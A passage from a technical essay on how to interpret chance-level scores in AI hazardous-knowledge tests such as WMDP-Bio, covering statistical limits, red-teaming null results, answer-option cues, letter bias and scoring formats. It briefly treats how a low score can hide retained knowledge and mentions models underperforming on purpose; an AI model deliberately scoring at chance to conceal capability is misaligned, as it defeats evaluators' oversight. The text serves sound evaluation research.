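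Testing subtopics separately makes false positives more likely. WMDP-Bio has six topics, and if an evaluator tests each at the 5% level, a model that only guesses has a 26% chance of scoring significantly above chance on at least one. One such score is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, though on a dangerous topic it would be a good reason to ask the model more questions.

For a claim of absence, the more important mistake is setting an upper limit too low. With six 95% limits, the chance that at least one is too low can also reach 26%. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of limits. *PRISM* did this for its five equivalence claims, allowing each an error rate of 1% instead of 5%. With six topics, the correction raises the limit on k for the 240 virology questions from 6.1% to 8.9%.

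An evaluator doesn't need this correction to make the single claim that every topic is below a preset margin. If that claim is false, at least one topic is really above the margin, and that topic has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. The correction is necessary if the evaluator reports only the topics that passed.

All these limits assume that questions are independent, which is often untrue. If several questions come from the same source, a model that has learned the source may get all of them right, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger pool, and recalculated the standard errors for three existing tests to allow for related questions. The corrected error was about three times as large as the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, but only 10%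 larger on another reading test.

Li and colleagues drew on biology papers to generate WMDP-Bio questions, so some questions may be related in this way. If the standard error were three times as large, as on DROP, a score of 25% would limit k to about 8% instead of 2.7%. This correction matters for conclusions about biology knowledge in general. It isn't needed for a claim about these 1,273 questions only, because the uncertainty then comes from luck in guessing, and one lucky guess doesn't make another more likely.

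Asking the same questions repeatedly can reduce the effect of luck. If a model that knew nothing guessed afresh each time, ten attempts at 100 questions would shrink the standard error from 4.3 points to 1.4, the same as asking 1,000 separate questions once. Real models tend to repeat their answers, so evaluators can't treat the attempts as 1,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question, then calculating the error across questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can automate this kind of adjustment and also correct for multiple tests. But no adjustment helps with a model that always answers A, because its score is just the share of questions for which A is correct. Shuffling the options would reveal this habit.

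### How much evidence a null result provides

Confidence limits give the range of values compatible with a score. To measure how much the score should change someone's mind, researchers can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For example, the first hypothesis might be that a model knows none of the answers, and the second that it knows 10% of them. If the result is eight times as probable under the first, the odds in favor of the first rise eightfold. Researchers often express the ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a factor of eight is three bits.

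Suppose a model gets 318 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions right. That score is about 29 million times as likely if the model guesses every answer as it is if the model knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest. Compared with a model that knows 2%, it is only about twice as likely. On a 100-question test, a score of 25% is less than four times as likely from pure guessing as from a model that knows 10% of the answers.

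Now suppose the alternative is that the model knows 12% of the answers and distractors cut its success on the others to 15%. Its expected score is also 25%, so the ratio is one to one and the result provides no evidence, even with a million questions. The enormous ratio in the first comparison therefore depends on having ruled out this alternative by other means.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies likelihood ratios to a different kind of null result. In red-teaming, testers send a model prompts designed to produce harmful output and count how often they succeed. The harm rate is the share of prompts that succeed. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result, with no harmful outputs in n prompts, favors an acceptable harm rate over one twice as high. If the higher rate is p, the likelihood ratio is

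[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

and the result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and the number of prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold.

| Harm rates compared | Evidence from a clean result on 520 prompts | Odds shift by a factor of | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.779 bits | 13.7 | 458 |
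| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.038 bits | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.004 bits | 1.003 | 460,514 |

At a harm rate of 1%, about five of the 520 prompts should succeed, so seeing none is informative. At 0.001%, a clean result is almost certain under both hypotheses, so it provides practically no evidence. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to provide useful evidence about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

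A test that produces no harmful outputs always gives an upper limit on the true harm rate. If that rate is p, the probability of no harmful outputs in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation. A developer can always report this limit, but it offers little reassurance about a harm that would be catastrophic at a rate of one in 100,000.

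Larger benchmarks are an inefficient way to get more evidence. Kaur instead proposes using a procedure that succeeds often against dangerous models and seldom against safe ones. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers adapt each prompt to the last answer. The 90% has to come from a positive control, meaning a test on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report this success rate.

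### Harm rates and knowledge scores

The limit of 0.57% for a clean red-teaming result is far lower than the limits for chance-level scores, but it applies to how often a model produces harmful output, not to how much it knows. A model with a harm rate of zero in testing may know everything in WMDP and refuse to discuss it. Kaur emphasizes that a harm rate depends on the prompts, the testing procedure and the rule for deciding what counts as harmful, as well as on the model, so a stricter judge could find a higher rate in the same outputs.

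A chance-level multiple-choice score limits k less tightly than a score of zero on open questions, because models can guess. A model that knows none of the answers should get no open questions right, but it should get a quarter of four-option questions right. Nobody can tell which of a model's correct answers were guesses. On 520 four-option questions, a chance-level score limits k to 4.2%. If the same questions had no options and a guess could never succeed, getting none right would limit k to 0.57%, about a seventh of that limit. But Frary notes that people can recognize answers they can't produce. The same may be true of models, so a model that fails the open questions might still help a user choose among several options.

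A limit on k also doesn't give us a limit on harm. A model that knows 2.7% of the answers on WMDP-Bio could give useful replies to more than 2.7% of an attacker's questions, because an attacker who discovers what the model knows can keep asking about it. Someone whose only obstacle is the critical step covered by those 34 questions would get the right answer every time.

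## Checking the questions, the wrong options and the real baseline

The know-or-guess model assumes that an AI with no knowledge scores 1/m. This is true only if the options don't help or mislead it. On WMDP-Bio, a person who knows no biology can score 46% by always picking the longest option. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what an AI with no knowledge would score on a test before concluding anything from a score of 25%.

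### How wrong options move a score

Whether a question tests knowledge depends largely on its wrong options, or distractors. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned quiz questions into multiple-choice ones in two ways. For the question of which European country first abolished capital punishment, the answer key gives Norway. When they took distractors at random from the answers to other questions, they got "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". Anyone who knows that Norway is a country can answer that version, so the nominal chance level of 25% is not the real baseline for someone who doesn't know the history. When they asked a language model for plausible distractors, they got Germany, Italy and Poland, and someone who doesn't know the answer has to guess.

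The wording of wrong options can also reveal that they are wrong. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a test about invented authors, whom a model can know about only if researchers teach it the material. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, answered more than 60% of the questions correctly without being taught it. One question asks how a writer uses her Chilean background in her novels. It has six options, so random guessing would succeed 17% of the time, but all five wrong options contain words such as "inaccurately" or "erroneously", and the correct one doesn't.

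Flawed questions can also lower the scores of models that know the material. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, describe a question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct option is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor, and the models taking the test split between the two. The team checked twelve benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. (Badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons, so the writing need not explain the whole gap.)

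Answer keys contain mistakes too. The key to the capital punishment question is doubtful, since San Marino abolished the death penalty in 1865, four decades before Norway did so for peacetime crimes. With San Marino among the options, the question would penalize models that knew the answer. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test with 380 multiple-choice questions, had experts review questions with extreme results, such as those that almost none of 21 models had answered correctly. It then withheld 21 questions from scoring, 2 for removal and 19 for revision. The questions that the experts didn't review may also contain faults.

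A small share of wrong keys can't bring a knowledgeable model's score down to chance across a whole test. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still score about 90%. The best model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* chose the keyed answer to 86.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions, so most of those keys are presumably right. The risk is greater in a small group of questions, where a few wrong keys could hide much of a model's knowledge about one step in an attack.

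### What the options in WMDP-Bio give away

The 46% figure for the longest option comes from an audit in *Deep Ignorance*. The team also gave three open models the four options without the question and asked them to pick the answer. The models' scores, known as choices-only baselines, were 54.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, 51.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 50.1% for OLMo 2 32B, all at least twice the chance level. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.3 scored highest and its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

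All three models chose the correct answer to the same 405 questions without seeing the questions. If each had guessed at random, we would expect about 20 such questions. One of the 405 asks what a particular enzyme does when an influenza virus copies itself. The correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four, so a model could pick it for its length. The option accurately describes a well-known process, so a model could also pick it using some knowledge of virology.

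The team classed these 405 as shortcut questions, which can be answered from cues in the options without the tested knowledge, and called the other 868 the robust subset. But the robust subset still contains cues. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that the three models got 34%, 29% and 27% of the robust questions right from the options alone. Those figures probably understate the remaining cues, because the selection removed exactly the questions on which these three models agreed, and a different model might use other cues.

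Prompting a model is also a weak way to look for cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct options without seeing the questions, then tested it the same way on questions outside its training set. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test where chance is 10%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without the training. Even the trained scores are lower bounds, since a better classifier might find more cues.

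These figures measure how much the options reveal to a model that has practiced on them. A model taking a safety test has usually had no such practice, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model may not use shortcuts when it can also see the question. Training a classifier is therefore a good way to find out how badly written a test is, but prompting a particular model with the options alone is a better way to estimate what it would score if it didn't know the answers.

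### Shortcuts and inferred questions

A model can also answer without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the soda can because people recycle cans.

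To separate the two, the team asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options and then guess the question. When a model picked the right option but guessed a different question, the team counted the answer as a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. The method may miss some, because a model could choose an option for its length and then work out a question to fit. Still, most of the 83% may reflect understanding.

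This distinction matters when claiming that a model lacks knowledge, because inferring the question takes knowledge. A model that can work out from four protein names what an examiner would ask must know something about those proteins. The three models in the WMDP-Bio audit know a lot of biology, so their scores of 50% to 55% probably overstate what an ignorant model would get. Picking the longest option requires no biology and scores 46%, so that figure is a safer estimate of what shortcuts alone can achieve on this test. It only estimates what is possible, since an ignorant model might not use the rule.

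### Scores of models that never learned the material

The models trained for *Deep Ignorance* provide a more direct estimate. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept those documents if a classifier judged them harmless. The table gives the scores on WMDP-Bio.

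| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite fit together: its scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall.)

On the full test, the filtered models scored about 40%, which is less than choosing the longest option every time would score. A model could therefore get 40% without any knowledge of hazardous biology, even though the know-or-guess formula, with a chance level of 25%, would imply that the filtered models knew a fifth of the answers. The unfiltered model beat the longest-option rule by only seven percentage points.

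The filtered models' scores of about 34% on the robust questions are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 got the same proportion right from the options alone, without seeing the questions, so the remaining cues in the options could account for the whole excess over 25%. The filtered models may also have kept enough general biology to rule out some options. When the team scored them without showing the options (cloze scoring, which the next section covers), their scores fell to chance, which suggests that much of the help came from the options.

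The strong filter on biology documents lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust questions. If a model could answer the shortcut questions from cues such as length, removing those documents should have made little difference. Knowledge of biology therefore seems to help with many of the 405 shortcut questions, either because a knowledgeable model can recognize the true statement or because the questions concern facts that are easier to learn. An evaluator who discards them loses some of the questions that best distinguish a model that knows the subject from one that doesn't.

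Using shortcuts may also depend on some familiarity with a subject. The same team trained models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. The team expected the models' scores to fall further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The team suspects that the documents made the models more sensitive to biological concepts, which helped them exploit cues in the options. If so, a model that is good at multiple-choice tests in general may not be as good at guessing in a field it has never read about.

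### Why a score of exactly 25% needs explaining

Models that learned little of the material in the first place score about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Suppose an altered model of similar size scores 25%. By the usual criterion, it has forgotten the subject completely. But if an ignorant model should score about 40%, 25% is about 11 standard errors too low, which bad luck can't explain. An evaluator who insists on 25% could reject a model that really is ignorant and accept one that has something wrong with it.

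One innocent explanation is that the model is too weak to use the cues. The evaluator can check this by giving the unaltered model the options without the questions. If it also scores about 25%, 1/m is a reasonable baseline for that model. If it scores 40%, the alteration has changed more than the answers it was meant to remove.

A low score may result from the way the model was altered. RMU, for example, disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text, which could prevent the model from comparing the options as well as from recalling facts. A lower score wouldn't then mean that the model knew less. In *Deep Ignorance*, a method of this kind called circuit breaking produced lower scores on the robust questions than filtering did, but further training on unrelated text soon undid its effect.

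General damage to the model would also lower the score, as it did for the gradient-ascent model whose MMLU score fell to chance. Answering every question with the same letter would lower it too, but would produce a score of 25% only if the answer key is balanced. *RippleBench* (2025) generated about 353,000 questions from Wikipedia articles on topics related to WMDP-Bio. The correct option is C for 44.1% of the questions, B for 37.6%, A for 10.2% and D for 8.1%. A model that always answered C would therefore appear knowledgeable because it would score well above chance, while one that always answered D would score far below it.

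*RippleBench* presents this imbalance as harmless for comparing a model before and after unlearning, because both versions face the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters. If unlearning made the model favor D, the score would drop even if the model had lost no knowledge. Shuffling the options removes the problem. Counting how often the model picks each letter and the longest option takes little effort and can reveal which explanation is likely.

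### Whether the questions cover dangerous knowledge

A test can have excellent distractors and still ask about the wrong things. Psychologists call the fit between a test's questions and the subject it is meant to cover content validity. It affects the baseline because if some questions are harmless, a model that has lost only its dangerous knowledge should still be able to answer them, and so should score above chance.

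The ideal score of about 30% that *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* gives for WMDP-Cyber depends on the 20 of 128 sampled questions that a human rater judged harmless. Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

The harmless questions are mostly basic, so 58% is probably too low for them. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the result would be 37%, which is what it scored after the paper's own unlearning method. The estimate also depends on a small sample and on one judgment of what counts as dangerous. From sampling error alone, the harmless share of the full test could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%.

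The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 43%, gives a floor of about 28%. The version with rotated activations scored 26.5%. The difference could be luck, but the score gives no sign that the model kept the harmless knowledge. An evaluator could check whether it did by scoring the harmless questions separately.

*SHRED* reports that many WMDP questions fall outside the documents used for unlearning, based on a search of those documents for the longer words in each correct answer. The search found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

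Even 46.1% is too high, because a matching word doesn't mean that a document teaches the answer. One question about how Windows stores passwords matched on the word "special", which the search found inside "specially" in a document about attacking graphics memory. The team examined five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge, so it estimates that the documents cover 10% to 15% of the questions. Five matches are too few to support such a narrow range. With one genuine match in five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%, so the documents might cover almost none of the questions or as many as a third.

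By either figure, unlearning with these documents can lower the score to 25% only by disrupting many answers the model learned elsewhere. That could be good for safety if those answers are dangerous too, but it could also mean the method has made the model bad at computing in general.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered its models' training data using a keyword list drawn from the biology documents released with WMDP. The filter is therefore likely to remove more of the material that WMDP-Bio covers than of the hazardous biology that the benchmark's designers left out. A second set of questions, written by people who haven't seen the keyword list, would show how large the difference is.

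Some questions also require skills other than the knowledge they are supposed to test. One WMDP-Cyber question asks for the output of a short C program that repeatedly scrambles some numbers, and the four options are strings of 16 hexadecimal digits. A model with no tools may have to guess, however much it knows about hacking, while a model that can run code will get the answer at once. Questions like this pull the scores of dangerous models toward chance, even though an attacker could easily give such a model a tool for running code.

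### Other formats and their chance levels

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by writing better questions. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit for generating questions about multiple sclerosis and brain scans, rejects any question whose correct option is more than four words longer than the distractors or more than 1.15 times their length. These thresholds are rules of thumb that nobody has validated, but they would make it much harder to score well by choosing the longest option.

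Repairing existing questions is harder. Balepur and colleagues told three models which writing errors TruthfulQA questions contained and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error. Many evaluators therefore choose a subset of the questions or change the format. The table gives the chance level for four such remedies.

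| Remedy | Chance level | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust subset of WMDP-Bio | 25% | Loses about a third of the questions, and some cues remain |
| Ten options | 10% | Needs six more good distractors per question |
| Select all correct statements, scored by exact match | 6.7% with four statements, 0.1% with ten | Gives no credit for partial knowledge |
| Free answers | Close to 0% | Needs a reliable grader and questions that make sense without options |

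A robust subset is the easiest remedy because it uses questions that already exist. If a model scores exactly 25% on the 868 robust questions, the upper limit on k, the share of answers it knows, is 3.2%, slightly higher than the 2.7% for the full test. But this limit again assumes random guessing, and subsets don't always remove the cues. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, chosen partly to reduce success without the question. When Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original. So even when prompted models can't answer from a subset's options alone, a trained model may still find patterns in them.

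Adding options lowers the chance level, and with good distractors it would also tighten the limit on k. With ten options, a chance-level score on 1,273 questions would limit k to about 1.5%. But nine good distractors are hard to find. A language model wrote the extra ones for MMLU-Pro, and Balepur and colleagues found that the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. Implausible distractors help a guesser, while extra correct options hurt a model that knows the answer, so the two faults could partly cancel out and leave a score that looks reasonable.

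The evidence is mixed on whether MMLU-Pro has more shortcuts than MMLU. The trained classifier's score is further above chance on MMLU-Pro, but the stricter method that excludes inferred questions flags 12% of questions in both tests. Either way, an evaluator can't assume the baseline for a ten-option test is 10%.

When a test asks for every correct statement, guessing rarely produces a high score, so high scores like those Reflection AI reports are strong evidence of knowledge. Low scores are much weaker evidence of ignorance, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model classifies each statement correctly 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and its mistakes are independent. It would get 24% of the four-statement questions right but only 3% of the ten-statement ones. Even at 3%, an attacker could still get considerable help from this model in judging which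 steps in a procedure are sound. Evaluators who use this format to argue that knowledge is absent should therefore also report the share of individual statements the model classified correctly. They should check the choices-only baseline too, since a true statement may be recognizable without the question.

If a model has to write its own answer, it can't use the length of the options or work backward from them. Such answers used to be hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model judges whether the response means the same thing as a reference answer. They tested it on difficult mathematics problems, where software can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while a much larger model that judged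 the answers without a reference scored 0.72. Multiple-choice versions of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models chose the correct options for problems they couldn't solve. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice.

Mathematics answers are easy to grade because two answers are usually either equal or not. In biology, a correct explanation can take many forms, and a grader that rejects unusual wording would understate what a model knows. A grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers raises the chance level to 2%. To deal with this, World-Class Biology, a free-answer test that Reflection AI also ran, uses three models as graders. They receive a reference explanation and a list of required points for each question, and the majority vote decides the grade. Beam scored 37.9% on the test's 96 questions, where a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with PhDs.

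Beam also refused to answer 4.9% of the time, and its score rises to 39.8% if we leave those responses out. The difference could be much larger for an altered or heavily safeguarded model. A model that refuses every question scores zero, the same as one that knows nothing, so a free-answer test needs a separate count of refusals.

Some questions, such as "Which of the following is the best practice?", have no definite answer without the list of options. *Deep Ignorance* had to drop 197 questions from WMDP-Bio to score it without visible options, leaving 1,076. If a model got none of the remaining questions right as free answers, with a perfect grader and no refusals, k would be at most 0.3%, though the model might still recognize correct answers that it couldn't produce.

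## Checking how the model was asked and scored

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on the four-option questions in HellaSwag. The base version was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It scored 25.2% when it had to choose a letter, and 81.0% on the same questions when they compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each option. An evaluator who used only the first method would have seen a chance-level score from a model that could answer most of the questions correctly.

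### One question, three ways of scoring it

Consider again the question of which unit sailors use for a ship's speed, with the options fathoms, knots, bushels and leagues.

In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and the four lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the model passes if the correct letter is the most probable. Some evaluators instead let the model write a reply and search it for a letter. The two methods can give different answers, and *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which, when this happened, the written answers changed less after researchers reordered the options.

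In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The software adds each option after "Answer:" in turn and calculates the probability the model assigns to that text. The model gets the question right if it assigns a higher probability to "knots", the correct option, than to any of the other three.

The third method is to let the model write its own answer without seeing the options, and have a person or a second model grade it.

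A model that always answers A fails the first test, even if it assigns the highest probability to the text "knots" and writes "knots" when asked. A model that has learned only what fathoms, bushels and leagues measure can pass the first test by elimination and fail the other two. A grader that searches for the word "knots" will mark the correct answer "nautical miles per hour" wrong.

Cloze scoring needs a correction for length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model processes, so longer options tend to get lower probabilities. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, describes four methods. Suppose the correct option is "nautical miles per hour", and the model gives it a log-probability of −6, compared with −4 for "fathoms". The table applies each method to these invented figures.

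| Method | Nautical miles per hour | Fathoms | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −6 | −4 | Fathoms |
| Divide by number of tokens | −6/4 = −1.5 | −4/2 = −2 | Nautical miles per hour |
| Divide by number of characters, counting the space before the answer | −6/24 = −0.25 | −4/8 = −0.5 | Nautical miles per hour |
| Subtract the log-probability without the question | −6 − (−14) = 8 | −4 − (−11) = 7 | Nautical miles per hour |

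Without a correction for length, cloze scoring can mark a model wrong on an answer it has learned, because longer answers tend to get lower total probabilities. This error would be common on WMDP-Bio, where the correct option is often the longest. Another scoring method measures how much the question raises the probability of each answer. Gu and colleagues use it for tests whose answers contain unusual words, since a model may give a rare term a low probability even when that term is correct. Many WMDP-Bio answers are technical terms such as protein names. *Deep Ignorance* corrected for length but not for rarity, so this method would be a useful check on its chance-level cloze scores.

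### Knowing the answer but missing the letter

Letter scoring requires the model to choose an option, such as knots, and then connect it with its letter, B. Researchers call this second step binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examined this process in two small open models by training simple classifiers to identify the models' choices from their activations. Once a model had processed the last option, a classifier could identify the chosen option's position in the list. Classifiers could identify its letter only later, near the point where the model answers.

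The team then reassigned the letters at random but kept the options in the same order, so that the third option might be labeled A. The early activations still revealed the position of the option the model would choose but not its letter, and the activations near the answer revealed the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterward. If the lookup failed, a model that had chosen the correct option would still give a wrong answer.

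Weaker base models often haven't learned the second step. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with seven billion parameters, through its training. For about the first 400 billion tokens, its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance while its cloze score already showed some knowledge. The letter score then rose and overtook the cloze score. They also compared 15 finished base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest scored near chance on letters but above it on cloze. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% on letters and 69.0% on cloze.

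Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found a similar reversal in 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They turned each option into a statement, such as "Sailors give a ship's speed in knots", and checked whether the model gave the true one the highest probability. Small models often did much better on this test than when asked to choose an answer, while large models did much worse. A chance-level letter score is therefore weak evidence of ignorance in a small base model, and a chance-level cloze score is weak evidence of it in a large one.

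But model size isn't the only factor. The base version of Mistral Small scores 92.8% on ARC-Challenge when answering with letters, so it can match letters to options, but it fails to do this on HellaSwag, which asks for the next sentence of a story. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models without worked examples and found that the better format depended on the test.

| Test | Task | Letters | Cloze |
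|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a description | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (two options) | Completing practical instructions | 60.3% | 78.0% |

WMDP questions look more like MMLU than HellaSwag, so answering by letter will probably suit a capable model better. But looking at the questions is an unreliable way to choose a format. When Lee and colleagues used a classifier trained on human judgments to pick a format for each MMLU question, all 22 models scored lower than in their better format, by an average of 7.9 points.

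Gu and colleagues' rule is to run both formats and keep the better score. This rule also suits claims that a model lacks a capability, because it makes knowledge harder to miss. It raises the chance level slightly, from 25% to an average of about 25.7% on WMDP-Bio for a model that guesses independently in both formats. A more serious problem is that the better score may come from shortcuts in the answer options. This may have happened with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored at chance only on cloze. An evaluator who reports only the cloze score has to explain why the higher letter score doesn't reflect knowledge.

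The question format can change which model appears to know less. In the same experiments, models altered by circuit breaking scored lower than filtered models when answering by letter, but slightly higher on cloze questions.

### Preferences for particular letters

Many models favor certain letters when they are unsure. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*. GPT-2, an early language model, scored 23.1% on MMLU by answering A almost every time, because A is the correct letter for about 23% of the questions. When they rearranged the options so that A was never correct, the score fell to 0.7%. When B, C or D was the letter that was never correct, the score rose to about 33%. A model that chose each letter equally often would have scored 25% on all four versions.

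The preference can also distort the scores of models that can answer some of the questions without guessing. In the same tests, a model from the Mistral family scored 39.3% on the original questions, 27.3% when A was never correct, and 51.2% when D was never correct.

Counting how often a model picks each letter can also reveal a milder preference. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and got 84% of 50 test questions right. The system chose D 22 times, though the correct letters were probably spread about evenly. The researchers then asked each question with the options in several orders and took a majority vote. This changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy to 92%. With so few questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

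A more thorough method is to put every option under every letter and average the probabilities the model gives to each option's text. Suppose a model that leans toward A gives fathoms 48% and knots 33% when fathoms is option A. Rotating the options through all four positions gives each one the same benefit from being A, and the averages might then be 46% for knots and 21% for fathoms. This can reveal knowledge that the preference for A was hiding, but not if the model always answers A.

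Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured letter preference in newer models. They ran MMLU four times, once with every correct option under A, once under B, once under C and once under D. The table gives the difference in percentage points between a model's highest and lowest scores across the four runs. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

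| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Having the models write out their reasoning reduced the effect in most of them, but not in GPT-5.2. Worked examples made the effect much larger in the smallest model, possibly because some letters were the correct answer more often than others in those examples. The effect can also be larger in languages other than English. With reasoning and no examples, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic.

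None of these models had an incentive to underperform, so choosing some letters more often than others isn't by itself a sign of deception. *Bits or permutations?* measured how often a model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered, across 41 models or model versions and 12 benchmarks. The rate was related to the model's accuracy and uncertainty. A model that is trying to answer correctly but doesn't know the subject may therefore choose one letter much more often than the others.

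### Ruling out unfamiliarity with the format

A model may also do badly because it has had little practice with this kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that differences in practice distort comparisons between models. They propose training every model on the same relevant material before testing it. According to their employer, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer models no longer scored higher on MMLU after this adjustment than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller model size, which suggests that some small models had scored near chance because they lacked practice.

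*Deep Ignorance* had to consider this possibility. Its models were trained on 550 billion tokens, not many more than OLMo-7B-0424 had been trained on when it began to show that it could answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Filtering might also have removed multiple-choice questions along with the hazardous biology, leaving the filtered models with less practice at the format than the unfiltered one.

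The team therefore trained two of its models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that its keyword filter flagged. On the 868 robust questions in WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% (18 more correct answers), and the model with the weak filter rose from 33.87% to 35.83% (17 more). The gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. If lack of practice had been lowering the filtered model's score, that model should have gained more than the unfiltered one. The result supports the team's conclusion that the filtered model lacked the knowledge being tested.

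The choice of training data may be a weakness. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension, whereas the test covers general knowledge. This matters less if the aim is only to teach a model to connect options with letters, which it can practice on any subject. Both models had already seen a large collection of instructions and questions during their original training, which the team thinks is why the extra practice made so little difference. A model without that background could gain much more, so evaluators need to repeat the check on their own models.

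Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* provides stronger evidence. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could evidently read a biology question, find the answer and choose the right letter. A lack of those skills therefore can't explain their low scores on similar questions without the text.

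Models altered by circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Something was stopping them from using information they had, so their low scores on ordinary questions are much weaker evidence that they lack the knowledge. This open-book test is a good control for any altered model and requires no further training.

### What a single direct answer leaves out

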